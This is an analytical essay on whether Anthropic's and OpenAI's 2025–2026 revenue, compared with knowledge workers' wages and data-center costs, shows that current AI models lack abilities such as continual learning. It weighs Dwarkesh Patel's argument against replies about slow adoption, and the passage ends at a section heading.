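# Does AI labs' revenue show that current models lack key capabilities?

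## What AI labs earn and what their revenue is compared with

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models and sell access to them. Their revenue is small compared with what employers pay people for the kinds of work the models attempt. Since 2025, writers on AI have disagreed about whether this gap shows that the models lack some ability human workers have, or only that revenue has not yet caught up with what the models can do.

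Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast of long interviews with AI researchers, argued in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) that current models lack continual learning. This is lasting improvement from experience and feedback while doing a job, as a human employee improves. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Patel later that year took to mean AI that could fully automate about 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Knowledge work is paid work that consists mainly of thinking, writing and using a computer. By December 2025 Patel was citing the labs' revenue as evidence that models lacked key abilities. Judging that argument requires the revenue figures, which are easy to misread.

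### Run rate and reported revenue

Journalists and investors usually quote a lab's run rate, which is its recent sales scaled up to a full year, not money it has already earned. Reported revenue is the sales a company booked over a past period under accounting rules.

Anthropic's way of computing its run rate is public because the company sold shares on the stock market in November 2026 and first had to file a prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US securities regulator. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, describes the method from the second amendment to that filing, dated November 10. Anthropic adds up the usage fees of the last 28 days and multiplies them by 13, since thirteen 28-day windows make 364 days. It then adds a month's subscription fees multiplied by 12:

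run rate = 13 × (usage fees over the last 28 days) + 12 × (subscription fees for one month)

In a hypothetical example, $5 billion of usage multiplied by 13, plus $1 billion of subscriptions multiplied by 12, would give a run rate of $77 billion. The multiplication also magnifies anything unusual in the period measured. A one-off $100 million project from a single customer would add $1.3 billion to the run rate, even if that customer never came back.

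Growth also makes the two measures differ. If a company's sales grow tenfold over a year at a steady rate, its sales for that year are about 39% of its run rate on the last day (0.9 divided by the natural logarithm of 10). Anthropic, for example, booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), while its run rate at the end of those nine months was about $71 billion by Ehsan's calculation.

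Anthropic warns that no outside party has verified its run rate, that the figure is not a forecast, that holidays can affect it, and that it may include fees from customers whom the company later finds to have broken its usage policies. Even so, the run rate is consistent with Anthropic's reported revenue for the September quarter, which comes to $67.8 billion when multiplied by four. That lies between the run rates for the end of July and the end of September. The run rate therefore seems to be a fair guide to Anthropic's pace of sales, though one strong month, such as October 2026, when it rose by 14%, is weak evidence of a trend.

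### The revenue record

Alphabet folds Google DeepMind's sales into its own, so the usable record covers Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Date | Anthropic run rate | OpenAI run rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about $1 billion | – |
| July 2025 | $4 billion | – |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | – |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | – |
| End of July to mid-August 2026 | $65 billion | about $40 billion |
| End of September 2026 | about $71 billion | about $50 billion |
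| End of October 2026 | about $81 billion | – |
| End of November 2026 | – | about $50 billion |

The oldest Anthropic figure comes from InterCapital, an investment firm that compiled it from press reports and company statements. The figure for July 2025, a month after Patel's first essay, is from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. The next three are from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). On these figures, Anthropic's revenue run rate rose about twentyfold in the fifteen months after July 2025.

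OpenAI is a private company, and its revenue figures become public through leaks. The $40 billion figure comes from an internal message by its co-founder Greg Brockman, cited in Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported a run rate of nearly $70 billion, but OpenAI told investors that it had ended that month at roughly $50 billion. The table uses the lower figure because it comes from the company itself. The newest figure is also $50 billion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the run rate at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below what the company had expected.

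Reported revenue is a steadier basis for comparing the two companies.

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.382 billion | about $3.4 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | about $5.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.555 billion | $6.7 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $16.956 billion | $10 billion |

Anthropic's figures come from its filing, except the one for early 2026, which Fortune (2026) took from company documents. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives OpenAI's revenue for the two latest quarters, and the figures for the two earlier quarters are calculated from the article's growth rates. OpenAI had more revenue than Anthropic until the spring of 2026. Anthropic then more than doubled its revenue in one quarter, and its growth slowed to 47% in the next.

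The two companies' columns are not fully comparable because Anthropic and OpenAI count some sales through partners differently. When a customer buys an Anthropic model through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole sale, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. A $100 purchase can therefore add $100 to Anthropic's revenue but much less to OpenAI's, so Anthropic's lead is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. This matters little when comparing revenue with wages, because the gap between them is far larger than any difference in accounting.

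### Revenue against wages

Patel compares lab revenue with the pay of the people whose work AGI would do. In a December essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel wrote that knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and that lab revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or ten thousand times too small. Patel reasons that an employer who now pays an analyst $80,000 a year should be willing to pay close to that for software that did the analyst's whole job. Across all such employers, the labs should then be selling trillions of dollars' worth of tokens, the small pieces of text they bill for. Because they sell far less, Patel infers that the models are much less capable than human knowledge workers.

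Four orders of magnitude overstated the shortfall even then. A ten-thousandth of $50 trillion is $5 billion, and Anthropic alone was selling at an annual rate of about $9 billion by the end of that month. OpenAI's sales in the following quarter ran at about $23 billion a year. The two companies' combined rate was roughly $30 billion a year, so the shortfall was closer to a factor of a thousand.

The gap between the labs' revenue and knowledge workers' wages has since narrowed a good deal. Anthropic now brings in $81 billion a year and OpenAI $50 billion, for a total of about $131 billion. If "tens of trillions" means $10 trillion to $50 trillion, that is about 0.3% to 1.3% of the knowledge-work wage bill. Other labs' sales would raise the share, but revenue would still be far below wages.

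The wage bill works better as a ceiling on what capable AI would earn than as a forecast. A lab earns the price it charges, which can be much lower than the wages its customer saves. If a model does work that would have cost $50 and the lab charges $1 for it, revenue rises by $1. The share of work that models do could therefore be considerably larger than the share of wages that labs collect. The comparison is still relevant to ability, because what customers will pay depends on what the product can do for them.

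### Revenue against the cost of data centers

Investors compare the same revenue with capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and the chips inside them. They want to know whether the revenue will eventually cover that spending.

The best-known version of this worry is AI's "$600B question", posed in June 2024 by David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Cahn started with the chipmaker Nvidia's data center chip sales, which were expected to reach an annual rate of about $150 billion by the end of 2024. Chips make up roughly half the cost of a data center, with energy, buildings and backup generators among the rest, so he doubled the figure to $300 billion. The companies that use the computing power also need a margin, which Cahn set at 50%, so he doubled the figure again. By this estimate, companies had to earn $600 billion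 a year from AI to justify one year's spending, far more than they were earning.

The gap remained eighteen months later. Sequoia Capital's December 2025 essay *AI in 2026* put end revenue from AI at tens of billions of dollars a year, against data center and energy investment on the order of trillions over the following five years. The $131 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic now take in is about a fifth of Cahn's old threshold, though this comparison leaves out other companies' AI sales.

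The labs rent much of their computing power, so a large part of the capital expenditure is on other companies' books, and the labs commit to paying those companies for capacity. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing capacity and supporting infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due from 2031 to 2045. Some of the contracts are "take-or-pay", which means Anthropic owes the money even if it uses less capacity than it ordered.

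If Anthropic's sales stayed at their October pace, they would cover the first year's payments and leave about $10 billion for everything else. From then until the end of 2030, the payments average about $117 billion a year, nearly 50% more than the October run rate. Anthropic has in effect bet that its sales will keep growing, though they need not grow nearly as fast as in 2026.

Analysts drew different conclusions from the filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was fairly relaxed about the finances. He noted that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and $131 billion on hand, and he thought it would need more computing power than it had ordered. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimated what an investor would earn by buying shares at a $2 trillion valuation. If the third-quarter slowdown persisted,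 next year's revenue would be about $82 billion and the investor would make 2.2% to 4.5% a year over a decade, less than on a US government bond. If revenue reached $193 billion, the return would be 11.4% to 13.9% a year. The firm thought an investor could not tell from six quarters of history which to expect.

Buyers of Anthropic's shares have so far been optimistic. The company's listing raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and in early December the shares traded 45% above their IPO price. Forlini reports that OpenAI, by contrast, was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round and expected to burn $45 billion of cash over the year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, adds that investors want a clearer picture than annualized revenue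 gives them.

Some of the demand is also circular. Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so part of what they invest returns to them as cloud revenue. Ehsan points out that this makes it hard to know how much of the cloud demand would exist without the investment. That is a problem for anyone valuing Amazon, but it is very little evidence about what Anthropic's models can do.

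The return on a data center depends on the abilities of the models that run there, but also on what the builder paid, when the site opened, how many rivals sell the same service, and what they charge. Suppose two labs each had a model that could do everything an accountant does. If they undercut each other until the price barely covered the cost of running the models, accountancy would be transformed, but neither lab would recover what it had spent on building, and their investors would lose money.

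Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, although its revenue rose by almost half and its models had not become worse at anything. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, traces the swing to $5 billion of short-term computing power. In the third quarter, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% and OpenAI's was −109%, meaning that OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. The two companies compete for many of the same business customers. A difference that wide reflects costs, prices and the mix of customers much more than any ability that one company's models have and the other's lack.

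Disappointing models can lower the return by reducing sales. According to the report that Forlini relays, OpenAI's flat autumn was at least partly due to the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. But one early tester who disliked it for coding recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 instead, and Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to how its models then compared with rivals'. A single lab's revenue depends heavily on its rank among competitors, and customers who switch labs have not concluded that AI cannot do the job. The two labs' combined revenue, which rose by about 48% in the third quarter, is therefore a better figure to compare with the wage bill than either lab's alone.

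## The case that low revenue reveals missing abilities

Patel's argument starts from what would happen if a model really could do a knowledge worker's job. He makes it most fully in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), and it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI with all the abilities of a human knowledge worker would be easier for a firm to take on than a new employee.
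2. Firms take on new employees all the time.
3. Firms would therefore take on such AI quickly, and its makers would soon earn trillions of dollars a year.
4. The labs earn far less than that.
5. So the labs' models lack some of the abilities of a human knowledge worker.

Nobody disputes that the labs earn far less than trillions of dollars. The argument depends on whether AI as capable as a person would spread and bring in revenue as fast as Patel thinks.

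### Why capable AI would spread quickly

People who think current models are already very capable often attribute the labs' modest revenue to slow diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology through firms and the economy. Patel calls this explanation "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He borrows his main reason from Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher at Astera, who points out that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy immediately. An engineer from Brazil can join a company without the company redesigning itself, because the engineer asks questions, finds out who is responsible for what, and adapts. Byrnes argues that true AGI could do the same.

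Patel thinks AI would be easier to put to work than the immigrant. It could read a company's messages and shared files in minutes and acquire whatever the company's other AI workers had learned. Hiring a person is also risky, because employers struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones and bad hires are expensive. With AI, an employer could run another copy of a model that had already done the job well.

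The comparison with immigrants also applies to the work a company may have to do before a model is much use, such as reorganizing its data and rewriting its procedures. Patel sees the need for this work as evidence that the model lacks key abilities, since a person who needed so much preparation would be a poor hire. Someone who believes in slow diffusion would attribute it to the difficulty of adopting a new technology.

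This argument works well for AI that can do everything a knowledge worker can, but it is much weaker for a model with most of those abilities, which could be very valuable and still need a firm to build around it. Low revenue may therefore show that current models fall short of AGI, but it does not imply Patel's stronger claim that they are "nowhere near as capable" as knowledge workers.

### Why Patel names continual learning

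Patel based this diagnosis on his own work. By June 2025 he had spent more than a hundred hours building tools for his podcast with large language models (LLMs), the kind of model the labs sell. He wanted them to rewrite automatic transcripts so that they read well, pick out clips to post, and help write essays. These tasks are short and self-contained, with text as both input and output, so they should suit an LLM. He rated the models five out of ten at them. He was bothered less by the score than that it never improved, whereas his human editors had become extremely good.

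Patel compares the problem to teaching the saxophone to a line of students, each of whom gets one attempt. As soon as a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. He thinks a user who keeps refining a model's instructions is in the same position as the teacher.

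Models do improve within a session through in-context learning, which means they adapt to what they read without any change to the model itself. When Patel writes an essay with a model, its early suggestions are bad, but after he shows it how he rewrote a paragraph, it can start to suggest good ones. When the session ends, the model loses what it had learned about his taste. Summaries help only a little. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code condenses long sessions into a summary and continues from it, but Patel found that it would often undo an improvement he had worked out with it because the summary had left out the reason for the change.

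A lab could instead train a model on Patel's tasks by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and reward and is mostly used on tasks whose results a computer can check. But nobody had to build a training program for each part of his editors' work. The editors noticed small things themselves and thought about what the audience liked.

This is one person's experience with mid-2025 models, on tasks where quality is partly a matter of taste. Patel mentions a similar case in *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Patel's friend Andy Matuschak had tried to get models to write good flashcards by giving them examples, letting them look material up, and fine-tuning them (training them further on examples), and was never satisfied. The case supports Patel's low opinion of the models but fits his diagnosis less well. Fine-tuning changes a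 model permanently, so forgetting at the end of a session cannot be the whole explanation.

The December essay extends the point from podcasting to jobs in general. At a dinner, a biologist told Patel and an AI researcher that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel drew the opposite lesson, because a human technician learns such tasks from a few explanations, while building one training process for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides and another for the next small task would not be worth the money. If each process cost $20,000, say, and a technician's job contained a hundred such tasks, automating that job would cost $2 million.

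Patel also sees evidence in the labs' spending. An industry now builds practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Patel argues that if models will soon be able to learn such skills on the job, teaching them beforehand is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close. The written version, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this effort to the era of expert systems, when engineers wrote specialists' reasoning into programs by hand. The effort led Millidge to expect AGI somewhat later.

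Patel considers the answer that the labs only need enough of this training to produce an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn properly. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century, and he notes that an AI researcher doesn't need to be taught PowerPoint. He also considers the answer that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. He accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but says that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company.

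The labs' spending is weaker evidence than he suggests. A lab that expected human-like learning in three years would still want to teach its models Excel now, because it could sell them to banks in the meantime. Spending on training environments suggests little more than that the labs do not expect the problem to go away within months.

### What Patel expected to happen

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on Patel's podcast that white-collar tasks were so valuable, and data on them so easy to collect, that AI should automate them within five years even if progress stalled. Patel disagreed. He thought less than 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear if progress stopped, though he expected models to take over a much larger share of tasks. Claude 4 Opus could already rewrite his transcripts, but he still paid a person to do it because the person would learn what he wanted.

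He also gave the dates on which he would take an even bet:

- **2028:** AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week. This includes tracking down receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices.
- **2032:** AI learns on the job as easily and quickly as a human, in any white-collar work. After six months, for example, an AI video editor would understand Patel's preferences and audience as well as a human editor would.

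Patel thought taxes would be hard for models because a model has to work for hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, which makes training slow, and because no record of people using computers compares with the text on the internet. In December he added that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He also predicted that by 2030 the labs would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year without having automated all knowledge work. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue is already $131 billion, well ahead of the pace he forecast, and by November 2026 he had shortened his timelines.

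### What a revenue gap can identify

Patel's "4 orders of magnitude" overstated the gap between revenue and wages about tenfold, but his argument depends only on the gap being large. However, the size of the gap is a poor measure of how much ability is missing. The two labs' combined revenue has more than quadrupled since he wrote, and it would be strange to conclude that their models are now more than four times as close to a human worker.

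A more serious weakness is that revenue doesn't indicate which ability is missing. Employers might decline to pay a salary for a model that learns well on the job but badly botches every tenth task, or for one that is perfectly reliable but forgets everything overnight. The labs' accounts would look much the same in either case. Patel's argument that the missing ability is continual learning rests on his hundred hours with the models, and the revenue figures don't strengthen it.

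Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a related objection in a comment on the June essay, preserved in an archived copy from the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job matters and doubted that white-collar work would be automated on a large scale without further progress. But he thought other weaknesses held models back on most useful tasks. When programming on their own, the models of the time could not match a human who had three hours, typically because they were bad at acting as agents or got confused. In three hours, a human has little time to gain an advantage by learning on the job. Greenblatt also guessed that fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would fix Patel's podcast problems, though Matuschak's experience is some evidence against that.

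Patel's December essay gives another explanation, unrelated to memory. The best knowledge workers produce a disproportionate share of the value, while all copies of a model are about equally capable, so people who compare a model with the median worker will overestimate what it can earn. By the same reasoning, revenue could jump once models match the best people. Patel also expects to revise his diagnosis. He writes that after real progress on continual learning, he will probably find that the labs still need "X, Y, and Z thing" to reach trillions in revenue.

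The mix of revenue is more informative than the total. Patel pointed out to Karpathy that coding dominated the labs' revenue from selling model access to software developers, although a general worker ought to be useful everywhere. Karpathy replied that code is text and that programmers already have tools that show exactly what an agent has changed, whereas slides are visual and have no such tools. Patel was not sure this was enough, since transcripts are text too. But the success of coding also fits Patel's own theory fairly well, because much of what a new programmer has to learn about a project is written in its files, where a model can read it afresh each time. Tests can also check code automatically, which makes reinforcement learning easier, so the success of coding does not settle which explanation is right.

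### Researchers who agree that something is missing

Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, estimated that AI agents would take about a decade to become as useful as an employee or intern. He says they lack continual learning, as well as raw intelligence, the use of images and other media, and the ability to operate a computer. He suspects that people process the day's events during sleep and store some of the result permanently in the brain, a stage that models don't have. A lab could let a model reflect on its work and then train it on those reflections, but the reflections turn out to be too similar. Karpathy observes that ChatGPT seems to tell only about three jokes. A model that trains too long on such uniform material gets worse.

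Karpathy is also scathing about reinforcement learning. If a model makes a hundred attempts at a math problem and three reach the right answer, training reinforces every step of those three, including the mistaken ones. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long piece of work yields only one small signal, whether the answer was right. A person would go back over the solution and work out which parts had helped.

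Karpathy agrees with Patel that current models lack key abilities, but rejects his reason for expecting revenue to reveal this. They disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karpathy looked for the effects of computers and the iPhone in the growth figures and could not find them, because such technologies spread slowly. He expects AI to keep growth at around 2% a year in the same way. Patel answered with the comparison to a skilled immigrant, who needs no one to arrange their integration. Karpathy replied that Patel was assuming a sudden jump to a fully flexible mind, when AI would more likely arrive with some abilities and without others. If so, the labs could make steady progress towards AGI for years without trillions of dollars suddenly arriving.

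Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, gives the most general reason why workers must learn on the job. He told Patel in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (September 2025) that the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance. Each worker deals with particular clients and colleagues, whose habits differ from the average. Sutton also thinks that with current training methods, what a model learns in one situation carries over poorly to others. Training a model on something new can even erase what it knew before.

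Patel had hoped that language models could be the base for such learning. Sutton thinks they are the wrong place to start, because they learn to imitate what people say and have no goal in the world that would let them check whether they are right. He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports his estimate that language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. His argument is about how minds learn, so he would presumably hold to it whatever the labs earned.

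Ilya Sutskever makes the argument closest to Patel's reasoning from economic results. Sutskever left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion. He told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025) that models do very well on hard tests while their economic impact seems "dramatically behind". One explanation he offers is that researchers want good scores, so they design training tasks that resemble the tests. He compares models to an extreme version of a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Most people would expect a student who does very well after only 100 hours to have the better career.

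Sutskever thinks the underlying fault is that models generalize far worse than people. In his view, this is why they learn poorly on the job and do unreliable work, as when a model fixes a bug by introducing a second one and then fixes the second by restoring the first. He still agrees with Patel about continual learning, and pictures a future superintelligence as a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. He thinks companies would have strong reasons to use such a learner, but he would not say how fast growth would be, because the world is big and different parts of it move at different speeds. Sutskever and Sutton have a stake in this diagnosis, since both run companies founded on the idea that the big labs' current recipe is not enough.

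### Revenue as a test of timelines

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used revenue differently. They made AI forecasts at the research group Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Patel is an investor in Mechanize. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), recorded before either of Patel's essays, Erdil estimated that AI would be able to do literally everything a remote worker does by around 2045, and Besiroglu estimated about five years earlier.

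They argue from how often AI has gained major abilities. Over the previous decade, it gained one about every three years, such as game playing, then language, then abstract reasoning. Each came with roughly a thousandfold increase in the computing power used for training. They estimate that computing power could grow by another factor of 1,000 to 10,000 before it took up a sizable share of world output. At the old rate, that growth would bring one more major ability, perhaps slightly more, but Besiroglu could name several that might be missing, including coherence over long periods, the ability to act independently, and a full understanding of images and sound. Erdil added that people underestimate how much a job involves. For example, an AI that books flights does not replace a travel agent, who spends little of the day booking flights.

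Patel asked Besiroglu and Erdil what would change their minds, and Besiroglu mentioned much higher revenue at OpenAI. He said $100 billion, which he gave perhaps a 40% chance, would not move him much, but something like $500 billion would. Patel, this time arguing the other side, said that customers who paid $100 billion for a system must be getting something done with it. Erdil answered that people pay trillions for oil, and nobody concludes that oil is about to transform the world economy.

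Patel treats low sales as proof that something is missing, while Besiroglu sets a level at which sales would count as a surprise and leaves open what lower sales mean. OpenAI's run rate of $50 billion is half the amount Besiroglu said would hardly change his view, and the two labs' combined $131 billion is about a quarter of the amount that would change it.

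## The replies: growth is fast and adoption takes time

Some of Patel's critics reply that firms need time to adopt even very useful software, while others argue that models can transform office work without learning on the job as people do. The best-known replies come from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. All three have a reason to think well of the models their company sells, but they also know more than most outsiders about how customers use them.

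### The capability overhang

In August 2025, two months after Patel's first essay, John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, put the essay's argument to Amodei on Collison's podcast, *Cheeky Pint*. Amodei saw a "huge overhang" in every area, meaning a gap between what existing models can do and what people use them for. His instinct was that use of the models then on sale could be a hundred times larger. He said that the head of a bank or an insurer often understands this, but has 100,000 employees whose job is banking or insurance and who know little about AI. As an example, he mentioned work with the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The report on a clinical trial normally takes about nine weeks to write. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote one in five minutes, and a person then took a few days to check it.

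Amodei also used slow adoption to explain why coding had grown faster than any other use. Programmers are socially close to the people who build AI, and some of them try a new tool within hours of its release. Karpathy and Patel attribute coding's growth to features of the work, such as being text or having a written record. If Amodei is right, sales to other professions should rise even without better models, whereas if Karpathy or Patel is right, most of that growth should come only after models gain new abilities.

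Collison suggested that if AI progress froze, companies would still have about ten years of good products to build on existing models, and Amodei agreed. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), explains why so much might remain undone. Patel had put a hundred hours into his tools, whereas an American doctor spends about twelve years in college, medical school and residency. Few firms would invest that much in a model while the technology is changing so quickly. If progress stalled, the investment would start to make sense, and firms would reorganize their work around what models do well instead of waiting for one that fits a job designed for a person. Mowshowitz therefore thinks Patel is wrong to claim that today's models would not transform the economy.

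On this account, rapid model improvement explains some of the labs' missing revenue, since a firm that expects a much better model in six months has a reason to wait. The argument is good but largely untested. Mowshowitz proposed that Patel start each session with samples of his own rewriting, and that Claude Code record the reason for every improvement in the code itself. He did not yet know whether the second idea worked. Matuschak had already tried examples and fine-tuning on his flashcards and was still dissatisfied.

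### Two exponentials

Amodei gave his fullest reply in an interview that Patel published in February 2026 as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He described two fast exponentials, the first in what the models can do and the second in how the economy adopts them. His evidence for the second was Anthropic's revenue, which went from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024, and to $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026, but the run rate rose about ninefold in the first ten months of that year.

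He used Claude Code to illustrate what slows adoption. A developer at a big company can set it up as easily as a developer at a startup, yet startups adopt such products many months earlier. At the big company, the product has to pass legal, security and compliance reviews. Executives have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million, explain the decision to managers two levels below, and plan how 3,000 developers will start using it. An old program that checks the company's code may also need rewriting, which the model can do once someone tells it to.

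Both kinds of customer can buy the same product, so a gap of several months between them is hard to attribute to the model. However, the model may be less useful at large firms because their code is older and messier, which could explain part of the gap.

Patel repeated his view that "diffusion is cope", but granted a slight slowdown. Neither he nor Amodei accepted that the models are basically AGI already and held back only by adoption. Amodei said that if a "country of geniuses in a data center" existed, everyone in Washington would know it. That is his phrase for the "powerful AI" that Anthropic has forecast for late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes powerful AI as a system that takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

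Some arithmetic shows how much of the revenue gap slow adoption could explain. Suppose, generously, that revenue grows tenfold a year only because customers are catching up with what a model can already do. A lag of *L* years then hides a factor of 10 to the power *L*:

- six months hides a factor of about 3
- one year hides a factor of 10
- three years hide a factor of 1,000

In December 2025 the labs' revenue was roughly a thousandth of knowledge workers' pay. At tenfold growth a year, adoption would have to lag by three years to explain the whole gap, but the delays Amodei describes at large firms last months. Even his hundredfold overhang, which would take two years to use up at that rate, would have brought revenue to only about a tenth of knowledge workers' pay. Missing abilities, or prices well below the wages that the models save, would have to explain the rest.

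### Why Anthropic does not bet on a date

Patel then asked why a company that expected a country of geniuses within a few years was not buying as much computing power as it could. Amodei answered that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure about how soon revenue would follow. He gave 90% odds that the geniuses would arrive within ten years, and his hunch was one or two. He said trillions of dollars in revenue might come a year or two after that, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. He still found it hard to see how the industry's revenue could fail to reach trillions before 2030.

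Data centers take a year or two to build, so a lab has to order them before it knows its sales. Amodei gave an example in which Anthropic's annual revenue is about $10 billion at the beginning of 2026. If revenue grew tenfold each year, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order $1 trillion a year of computing power in advance. But if revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold each year, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the annual cost of that computing power.

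Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing power to run a country of actual geniuses. If JPMorgan did not want to hire them, they could start their own companies or work on AI research for the lab. He thought Amodei's caution made sense mainly because such a system was still a long way off, and he suggested that Amodei's outlook was compatible with waiting ten years for trillions in revenue. Amodei said this was not his view. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), thinks a company growing tenfold a year must be cautious, because it will fail if it overextends itself.

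Amodei's purchases are weak evidence of what he expects. Ordering too little costs a lab some sales, while ordering too much can bankrupt it, so even someone who thought trillion-dollar revenue 80% likely would be foolish to stake the company on it. Patel's idea that the geniuses would found their own firms is harder to answer, because those firms would not have to wait for slow customers to adopt AI. Amodei could point only to delays outside any firm's control, such as clinical trials, and to diminishing returns from more research spending.

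### Lessons from electrification

Economists described such delays long before language models existed. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David examined why electricity took about forty years to raise productivity in American factories. Edison opened the first central power stations in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power at the end of the 1890s and only a little over half in the early 1920s.

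In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through overhead shafts and belts. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which gained them little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange the machines on a single floor in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the others. This usually required a new building, so owners whose old buildings were still sound had good reason to wait.

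Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) how the same process appears in economic statistics. A firm that adopts a new technology also spends heavily on retraining staff and redesigning its work. Statisticians count the hours and money spent on this but mostly do not count the resulting know-how as output, so the statistics at first understate productivity. Later, the know-how helps the firm produce more goods. The statistics then overstate productivity growth because they include the extra goods but not the know-how used to make them. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

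The J-curve describes customers' productivity, not the seller's revenue. A bank pays for Claude as it uses it, perhaps years before its reorganized departments become more efficient. So the J-curve can help explain why AI barely shows up in growth figures, but not why the labs sell so little. David's factory owners are a better parallel for the low sales, because they put off buying.

Patel's comparison with skilled immigrants implies that neither lag should apply to AI that a firm can hire like a worker. He has a point, because a capable model, unlike an electric motor, could do much of the reorganizing itself, such as rewriting the old program in Amodei's example. People would still have to approve its purchase, so the lag should shrink towards the time they need to make decisions, some of which need making only once. AI adoption already looks much quicker than electrification was. In Epoch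 AI's *AI in 2040*, a conversation between the group's director, Jaime Sevilla, and its head of data and trends, Yafah Edelman, one of them calls the spread of AI so far extraordinarily fast.

In *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, an interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and its head of economics, Peter McCrory, describe a different obstacle. They say that corporate data and tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down, constrain adoption. Economists would normally treat this as a reason for slow diffusion. But new employees pick up tacit knowledge in their first months on the job, so Patel could describe the same obstacle as a missing ability. In cases like this, the disagreement is partly about terminology.

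### Whether models need to learn on the job

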